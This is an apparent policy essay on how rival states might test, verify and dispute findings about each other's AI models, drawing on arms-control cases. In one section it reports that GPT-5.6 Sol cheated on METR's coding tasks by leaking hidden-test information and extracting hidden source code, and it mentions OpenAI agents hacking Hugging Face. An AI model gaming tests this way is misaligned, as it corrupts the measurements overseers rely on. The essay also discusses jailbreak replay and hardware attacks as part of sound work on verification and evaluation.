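Protection against a government is much harder. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by one. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted the keys that Intel and AMD hardware uses to sign its statements, and could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access, which a state would have if it kept the machine during a test. The tested state could then forge the statement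 and run a different model, while the testing state could steal the weights. To reduce these risks, the two could guard the machine together, or choose it at random from several, as the nuclear protocol does with its measuring equipment.

The best demonstration of output filters comes from nuclear weapons. In August 2000, American scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory showed a Russian delegation an instrument that measured a secret plutonium weapon part. It compared the part with agreed values, such as a minimum mass, and displayed only a red or green light for each. The problem is that the visitors have to trust the instrument, and the hosts have to be sure it has no hidden way to leak the data.

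In an AI test, the filter could be a program that reads each reply and reports only whether the model succeeded. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, as much information as about 125 characters of text. A thousand 500-word replies would run to about three million characters, and some of the replies might include working instructions for an attack. A rival that saw only the results could learn almost nothing that would help it copy the model.

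However, a filter that hides the model's replies would stop red-teamers from using each reply to write their next prompt. It would also stop them from noticing when the grading program was wrong, as OpenAI did in 2025 by reading Claude's replies. Suppose the probability of a flaw is 0.40 before testing, and experts have a 0.7 chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, with full access but only 0.4 with the filter. If they find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.17 with full access but only to 0.29 with the filter. The filter therefore suits tests with a clear right answer, such as whether a model got into a computer, better than it suits a search for jailbreaks.

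Testers could reveal fewer of their questions by choosing which ones to ask at random. Suppose they have 2,000 secret questions. They give the tested state a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list, so that they can't change it later, and both sides then pick 100 at random. The tested state sees only 5% of the questions. If the model would give a dangerous answer to 100 of the 2,000, the draw has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it would do so for only two, the chance is about 10%. This method needs no new technology, but it replaces the testers' judgement about where to look with a random draw, and that judgement is most of what a red team has to offer.

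Daley uses "filterability" for the general requirement that the answer inspectors need can be separated from everything else, and that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks that doing this against a hostile state is still conjecture.

### Where the comparison fails

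A chemical inspection can allow 108 hours before the team gets in because chemicals leave traces. A factory may not be able to clean up completely in that time, and the cleaning itself may look suspicious. In 1992 investigators collected soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq that Iraqi aircraft had bombed almost four years earlier, and a British laboratory found the breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin in it.

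Replacing an AI model takes minutes and leaves no trace in the new file. With the minimum 12 hours' notice and the full 108 hours' delay, a state would have five days to do it. It could also switch models after the testers leave. A cryptographic fingerprint would show on the next visit whether the file had changed, but not whether a different model had been running elsewhere between visits. Honest developers also change their models and filters often, so a fingerprint would usually be out of date by the next visit.

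The Huawei centre had this problem with ordinary software. Its oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre still couldn't confirm that the code it examined matched the code running on British networks. Huawei's method of turning source code into finished products made it very hard to get the same result twice.

If a model is on sale, testers can partly check that they have been given the same one by comparing it with the public version. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to copies they ran themselves. Using only statistical comparisons of the replies, they found that 11 services gave different output from Meta's published weights. A rival could use the same method to compare the model in the supervised room with the one customers reach over the internet, provided that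 both use the same filters and settings.

Stronger checks are still limited to fairly small models. Researchers have proved mathematically that a reply came from a particular set of weights without revealing them, but each proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Sealed hardware could sign a statement with every reply using much less computation, if developers ran their public services on it and it resisted tampering.

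These checks don't apply to a model that a state doesn't admit to having. The chemical treaty covers undeclared sites, but the accuser has to know where to send the inspectors. A chemical weapons plant needs deliveries, ventilation and waste treatment, which satellites and informants may detect. Training a large model also needs a conspicuous data centre, but the finished model doesn't have to stay there. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte each, so someone could walk out of the gate with them on a drive in their pocket. The chemical treaty's inspectors would have no right to search that person.

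## How would a disputed finding be settled?

Rival states could settle many disputes about a model's behavior by running the same input on the same version while both watch. Agreeing on what the result means would be harder. In arms control, accusations have gone unresolved for decades when the accused state could keep investigators out or when the states in dispute had to approve the verdict.

### What the two sides could disagree about

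Suppose Chinese testers announce that an American model wrote software that could shut down a power station's control system. The model's owner might deny that the model gave that reply. It might say the reply came from a different version, such as a copy the testers had retrained. It might say the software doesn't work. Or it might blame the testers' set-up, for instance because their prompt contained most of the answer.

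Some of these objections would be bluffs, but honest testers also disagree about scoring and set-up, as CAISI and DeepSeek did over DeepSeek's scores.

### One set of runs, three results

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much honest scoring choices can change a result. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

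GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
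|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. Leaving such attempts out avoids guessing what the model could have done honestly, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes makes some sense for a government that fears hacking, since an attacker doesn't care whether the model follows the rules.

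METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A hostile tester could truthfully have announced 270 hours and the model's owner 11. METR also believes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a second team might have recorded a different amount of cheating.

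OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this review to be only a check for confidential material, and did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. An agreement between rival states would need to let the tested state remove secrets from a report, but not findings.

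### Making a finding checkable

To repeat a finding, the other side needs the exact version that the testers used. A fingerprint of the weights isn't enough to identify it, because a closed model's behaviour also depends on its filters, its standing instructions and the software that lets it use tools. The fingerprint should cover the whole package. The two sides could then store an encrypted copy on the tested state's territory, with each holding half of the key. This would prevent the rival from taking the model home and the owner from fixing the flaw and then denying that it had existed.

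The testers should log every prompt, reply and setting, including those from failed attempts. Each entry can contain a fingerprint of the previous one, so that the fingerprints no longer match if anyone later deletes or edits an entry. If both sides sign the latest fingerprint every evening, neither can change that day's entries without the other being able to detect it.

Because a model's replies vary, one failed replay proves little. The two sides should agree in advance how many times to run the prompt and how many successes confirm the finding. Suppose they choose 100 runs and at least five successes. A jailbreak that works 10% of the time will pass about 98% of the time, and one that works 1% of the time will almost never pass. One that works 5% of the time will pass about 56% of the time, so the rules should call for a second batch of runs when the result is close.

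Even honest testers will often see their finding weaken on replay. If they try 200 prompts ten times each, and every prompt truly works 5% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times. The testers will naturally report that one. On replay its success rate will drop from 30% or more to about 5%, and the tested state may accuse them of exaggerating. They can avoid this by rerunning their best prompts before they make a claim.

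If a disputed reply is too rare to reproduce by repeating the prompt, the owner's machines can calculate how likely the model was to produce it. The calculation can help expose a forgery, because text from another source often contains words the model would almost never produce. But it can't prove that the model wrote the reply during the test.

Agents are harder to replay because what they do depends on everything they have read, so the testers have to save the emails, files and web pages that the agent saw. If it used the live internet, they may never be able to recreate the same conditions.

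Both sides also need to agree on how to grade replies, including what counts as cheating, before they see any results. They could test their grading program on a few hundred sample replies that specialists from both countries have marked. If the specialists disagree on a tenth of the samples, no program can be expected to settle a dispute that depends on a few replies.

### Proving a danger without spreading it

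Suppose American testers say that a Chinese model gave them correct instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. To convince Chinese officials, the testers would have to show them the reply and explain why it was correct, which would confirm a weapons method to a rival government. If the testers kept this information secret, the developer could answer that the model had produced nonsense. A laboratory experiment might settle the question, but it would require making the pathogen.

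A few cleared specialists from each side could read the model's reply in a locked room and leave their notes behind. The testers could publish a cryptographic hash of the reply straight away, so they could show later that they hadn't altered it. They could also try the same jailbreak on a harmless question that the model had been trained to refuse. If it worked, that would prove that the safeguard fails, but not that the model can provide dangerous information.

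These methods might satisfy the two governments, but other countries would still have to trust what those governments say. Sharing the jailbreak as evidence is also dangerous, especially if it works on an open-weight model, because nobody can fix copies that have already been downloaded.

### Yellow rain

The United States asked the world to trust secret evidence in the 1980s, and many scientists and policy analysts refused. On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and said that similar weapons had been used in Afghanistan. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes the case. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA, described aircraft releasing a sticky yellow rain that made people vomit blood and die, and they handed over leaves with yellow spots. Chester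 Mirocha of the University of Minnesota found three toxins called trichothecenes in a leaf sample from Cambodia, and Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University found three in a powder from Laos. American officials also cited defectors and classified intelligence.

An American army laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 80 samples. British scientists found none in about 70, including portions of samples that Mirocha had reported as positive, and French and Swedish laboratories couldn't confirm his results either. The accusers reasonably replied that many of the samples had sat on shelves for months, and a navy researcher had found that the toxins could vanish from a leaf in less than a week. The later tests may therefore have had little chance of detecting them.

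*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories examined at least 100 samples of the yellow spots under the microscope and that all consisted mainly of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture. In March 1984 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, went to Thailand with two bee specialists and watched wild honeybees drop a shower of yellow faeces over an acre or more. Refugees who said they had seen chemical attacks identified these droppings as the poison.

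Meselson was the leading critic of the accusation, so he had a stake in the answer. But government investigators from six countries, including the United States, also found the samples indistinguishable from bee droppings. The spots are very unlikely to have been a weapon.

The interviews were also flawed, because American officials asked leading questions that assumed attacks had taken place and Hmong military leaders chose many of the interviewees. When another American team questioned some of the same refugees between 1983 and 1985, it found little or no confirmation of their earlier accounts.

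Nobody had the power to settle the dispute. The UN General Assembly voted in December 1980 to send a group of experts, but Laos and Vietnam wouldn't let them visit the alleged attack sites. The experts could interview only refugees, and in December 1982 they reported that they could neither call the allegations proven nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) found that the US government was still repeating the charge in that year's report to Congress on Soviet violations. Robert Gates, at his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA, conceded that the claim about Afghanistan had been false, but the United States never withdrew the rest. Tucker still thought in 2001 that Vietnamese and Laotian forces might have used some other chemical. He cited a declassified 1969 American military memo listing four incidents in which North Vietnamese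 or Viet Cong forces seemed to have used an unidentified incapacitating agent on American troops.

Meselson and his colleagues accused Mirocha and Rosen of neglecting three forensic rules. The rules require investigators to protect samples from tampering, send parts of each one to independent laboratories, and test comparable samples from places where no attack occurred. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes a much better confirmed case. Two laboratories tested tissues from the same victim using several methods, and their matching results showed that the nerve agent sarin had poisoned the person, though such tests can't show who released the gas.

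AI testers can follow the same rules by fingerprinting the model, replaying the prompt on separate machines, and giving it to other models for comparison. Unlike a leaf, a saved model and prompt don't decay, and every copy is identical.

### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories and said its forces had captured documents proving it. Zanders (2023) points out in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that many of these supposedly secret documents had been on public websites for years. Zanders has advised the EU's delegation, which rejected the charges, but anyone could check whether the documents were already public.

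The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no inspectors. Its members can ask each other questions, call a formal meeting of all members, or complain to the UN Security Council. On 13 June Russia sent the United States questions and demanded answers within ten days. American officials replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promised to respond within 30 days of getting legible copies. Russia refused to wait and called a formal meeting.

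Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Russia pointed at the meeting to an American patent, the germs stored in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone said to be able to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and American funding. The United States and Ukraine answered, but according to Zanders, Russia kept raising new issues. Lentzos found in the published statements that 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight supported Russia's use of the procedure or thought that questions remained, but none of the eight joined Russia in alleging a violation.

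Despite this lopsided response, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) recorded only that the 89 member states present had reached no consensus. Zanders explains that all participants, including the accuser and the accused, must agree to any substantive conclusion. The only earlier meeting of this kind also ended without a verdict. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the meeting's British chairman reported that technical complexity and the passage of time made a definitive conclusion impossible.

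In October 2022 Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, and *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* notes that no other country has done so under the treaty. Russia proposed that the council's 15 members form a commission and report in about a month. Its 310-page dossier contained the same material that had failed to persuade the earlier meeting. Norway objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

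An investigation would have struggled anyway, because Russia had held some of the laboratories for months and nobody could have ruled out tampering with the documents or buildings. In August 2023 Russian diplomats were still arguing that their questions needed answers because the 2022 meeting had ended without consensus.

### A dispute from claim to verdict

Rival red-teamers could avoid some of these problems with a procedure agreed in advance. Under such a procedure, the Chinese testers in the earlier example might report that a jailbroken American model shut down a simulated power station in nine of 60 attempts. A panel of three engineers, one from each country and one whom both governments accepted beforehand, would then decide the facts by majority vote.

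On day 1, the testers hand over the prompt and their logs. This fixes the claim, so they can't do as Russia did and add accusations later. If they choose to keep the prompt secret for future use, the claim lapses.

**Day 3.** The two sides open the sealed copy and check its fingerprint. The owner could refuse, citing trade secrets, much as Laos and Vietnam kept out the UN experts. The panel can't make the owner open the copy, but the agreement could count a refusal as confirming the finding. That would give the owner a strong reason to cooperate, though its government could still withdraw from the agreement.

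On day 5, the panel runs the prompt 100 times, and the model shuts down the simulated station in seven runs, where the rules require five. The American engineer objects that in four of the seven the model exploited a bug in the simulator that no real power station has. The Chinese engineer answers that attackers use whatever bugs they find. The rules, written with cases like GPT-5.6 Sol in mind, exclude such runs and require a repaired simulator and a fresh batch. The second batch produces six shutdowns, none of them through a bug, so the panel confirms the finding.

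The owner then accuses the testers of exaggerating, because their 15% success rate has fallen to 6% in 100 runs. If the true rate were 15%, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of six or fewer successes. According to the logs, the testers tried several hundred prompts and reported the best one, which could explain the drop without any dishonesty.

**Day 8.** The owner argues that criminals could get the same help from an open-weight model. The panel tries the prompt on one, and it succeeds once in 100 runs, compared with six times for the owner's model. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so the panel needs several hundred more runs of each.

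**Day 12.** The larger batch confirms the difference, and the dispute is now over whether the attack would work on a real power station. The Chinese engineers may know that it would, because they have found the same weakness in equipment that stations use. Saying so would reveal a flaw that their own government might want to keep secret. If they stay silent, the panel can report only what happened in the simulator.

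The verdict therefore covers only the model's fingerprint, the two success rates, the test conditions and any objection from a panel member. It includes no judgment on whether the model is dangerous or anyone broke a promise. If the agreement also required both governments to approve a joint statement on what the result meant, they could deadlock as the treaty members did in 2022. The owner will probably repair the flaw, which gives the model a new fingerprint. The testers then have to run the prompt and some variations on it against the new version before the two sides can agree that the repair worked.

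## Are rival experts better testers than neutral auditors?

Rival experts will probably search harder than neutral auditors, and their own government will believe them more readily. Neutral auditors, who work for neither state, will probably get deeper access and convince the rest of the world more easily. But they are neutral only if the organisation they examine doesn't control their pay, access or reports, and AI companies still have a lot of control over all three.

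### How the two compare

A hostile government wants its experts to find flaws, much like the opposed advocates in the economic models. A neutral auditor isn't rewarded for finding them, and a company may not invite back an auditor who embarrasses it. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They stood by their findings but, according to Reuters, said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. However, a neutral auditor has less reason to keep a flaw quiet, because it has no spies who could use it.

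Neither rival experts nor neutral auditors are clearly more skilled. UK AISI, which works for a third government, has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. But a neutral team would struggle to judge a model's advice on weapons, because governments keep the relevant knowledge secret. It might have to borrow experts from those governments, as the UN inspectors in Iraq did.

Developers have given neutral testers more access than they gave each other. OpenAI withheld its models' private reasoning from Anthropic in 2025, but a year later it gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. Governments friendly to a company have also received access. In survey answers published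 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes early versions of its o3 model.

Neutral testers can leak secrets too. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A neutral team that examined both American and Chinese models would be an obvious target for both countries' spies. Still, a rival's own experts would take secrets home without anyone having to steal them.

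### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's honesty can depend on who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it usually cost to take the measurements.

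The sample covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. Over two years, about half of them followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
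- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The engineers' repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

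These figures can be converted to likelihood ratios like those used earlier for self-reports. Under the old rules, 44.3% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed 28.8 percentage points more readings than they should have. If they never failed a reading that was under the limit, they passed 65% of those over it (28.8 / 44.3). Under the new rules, they passed about 14% (5.4 / 38.5). For a government that starts with a 0.4 probability of a violation, a clean audit would lower that probability to 0.30 under the old rules and to 0.09 under the new ones.

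AI auditors would do less well than the Gujarat auditors, because an honest auditor can measure smoke but may miss a jailbreak. Suppose AI auditors find a real flaw 60% of the time and then hide it as often as the Gujarat auditors hid violations. A clean report would lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 0.4 to 0.34 under the old incentives and to 0.24 under the new ones, which make auditors more honest but no better at finding flaws.

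Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They think the changes depend on one another. Rechecking alone, for example, would do little if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Who decides what embedded evaluators publish?

AI companies still choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

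Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The two people said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

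Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

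A company's most valuable secrets are sometimes also the evidence that a model is dangerous. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

Auditors' financial ties are another problem. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funds.

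On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

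Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint and said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

A state that hosted neutral auditors could impose similar terms, and the auditors would have little leverage to resist them. A rival state would have more, because it could deny the host's testers access to its own models if the host censored the rival's report.

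### Would China accept the existing neutral testers?

The closest thing to a shared testing system is a network of government institutes founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not among its ten members, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

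The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Further exercises in 2025 covered agent testing and models' behaviour in many languages. The members wanted to find out why teams get different results from the same model, which matters for settling disputes. But they were friendly governments trying to agree on methods, not checking each other's honesty. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, around the time it completed its first guide to best practice.

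Beijing has reason to doubt that these institutes are neutral. Six of the network's ten members, including Britain and Singapore, signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), but the UN has no laboratory that tests leading models.

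China tests its own models separately. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI (2026). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT doesn't name the model in most of its results, so outsiders can learn little about any one of them. In July 2026 Chinese authorities also began building a new state-led safety benchmark, according to Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

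In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international AI agency that would grow out of the network. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments would gain access to advanced chips by accepting the agency's safeguards. The chips would be a real incentive for China, but Beijing would distrust an agency that grew out of an American-allied network from the start.

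### Argentina and Brazil

The most successful case of rivals inspecting each other is a nuclear agency that Argentina and Brazil run together. Both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and each had reason to fear that the other wanted a bomb. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (Kassenova, 2017) puts the number of facilities inspected at 76.

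An inspection is largely an exercise in bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares its nuclear material to its national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC. The visiting inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. They compare what they find with the records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 100 and shipped 80, it should have 520. If the inspectors find only 512, the operator has to explain the missing eight, unless the difference is within the measurement error. The inspectors usually work for their own country's nuclear bodies, but during an inspection they answer to ABACC. Because they come from the neighbouring country, they have a motive to look closely, and ABACC's rules govern what they may do with the information.

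The IAEA works alongside them under the Quadripartite Agreement, which the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. The agreement provides for joint inspections by the two agencies with staff from both countries (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*). The agencies share much of the work, but each reaches its own conclusion, so other countries have less reason to suspect two friendly neighbours of covering for each other.

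The IAEA's presence hasn't prevented every dispute. In 2004 Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides eventually compromised on how much the inspectors could see.

Argentina and Brazil took more than a decade to agree on reciprocal nuclear inspections. Their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, which led to informal meetings of experts, according to Physics Today. Elected governments took office in 1983 and 1985, and their presidents got on well and visited each other's enrichment plants. Nuclear Engineering International credits the experts who met regularly during those years with designing the inspections and helping to turn the rivalry into cooperation. The two governments agreed on the inspections in November 1990 and signed an agreement with the IAEA a year later. The IAEA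 agreement took effect in March 1994, according to Marzo (2021).

Both countries had reasons to prefer this arrangement. They had long resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without the bomb, and mutual inspection let them show good faith on their own terms. They also kept the right to develop nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for submarines. Neither had nuclear weapons, and their programmes were similar enough that each side revealed about as much as it learned.

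The United States and China meet few of these conditions. Their AI dialogue is only months old, the United States is ahead, and private companies own most of the models. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the uranium ledger, because a model's abilities don't have to add up to a declared total. ABACC is a better guide to how rival inspectors can work within a joint organisation than to how soon Washington and Beijing might create one.

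### Combining the two

States could combine rival and neutral testers in three ways. The table shows the estimated chance that a model has a flaw after a clean result, starting from 0.40 before testing. As before, the estimates assume that rival experts find a flaw 70% of the time and that third states expect them to hide half of what they find. The estimates also assume that neutral testers find a flaw 60% of the time, that third states trust them completely, and that the testing state suspects them of hiding half of what they find. Separate searches are treated as independent.

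| Design | Testing state's estimate | Third states' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rival experts alone | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Neutral team alone | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Rival experts attack, neutral staff control access and certify the logs | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neutral team tests, rival observers watch | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both test separately | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In the design with certified logs, neutral staff would set up the model, check its fingerprint, record every prompt and reply, and confirm how long the rivals searched. This would satisfy the testing state, because its own people did the work, and would reassure third states that the testing state hadn't hidden a success. It would also protect the tested state against invented findings. But the tested state would still expose its model's replies to its rival. The rival's experts could also notice a promising weakness, avoid trying it in front of witnesses,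 and finish the attack later through the public service. If third states thought this was common, their estimate would move back towards 0.30.

A neutral team accompanied by the rival's observers would suit the tested state best, because the rival would see less and have no control over the testing. The chemical weapons treaty's provision for a single observer is a precedent. Third states would probably accept the result if both governments had agreed on the team. The rival would be harder to satisfy, because its observers could see whether the team was making an effort but couldn't make it try the attacks they would have chosen. Suggesting an attack would also reveal what their government feared.

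Following Gujarat's example, both governments could pay into a common fund, draw the neutral team by lot from an approved list, and let the rival's observers pick a random fifth of the tests for a second team to repeat. If the first team had falsified ten of 100 results, the 20 repeated tests would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. This check would catch dishonesty but not a weak search for flaws.

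The table gives the lowest estimates when the two groups test separately and publish on the same day. A rival that kept a flaw secret would risk the neutral team announcing it, so the rival has more reason to be honest. However, the tested state exposes its model twice and has to pay for or supervise two sets of visitors. The two reports may also disagree, and each government would then quote the one it preferred. If both teams relied on the same published attacks, the second search would add much less than the table assumes.

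Neutral teams can use sealed hardware too. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one such test, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Unlike the earlier pilot with GPT-2, the test used a closed commercial model, but the hardware stayed on Google's premises, where a rival state would fear tampering.

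CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government institutes, separately tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. Beijing is unlikely to consider the British institute neutral.
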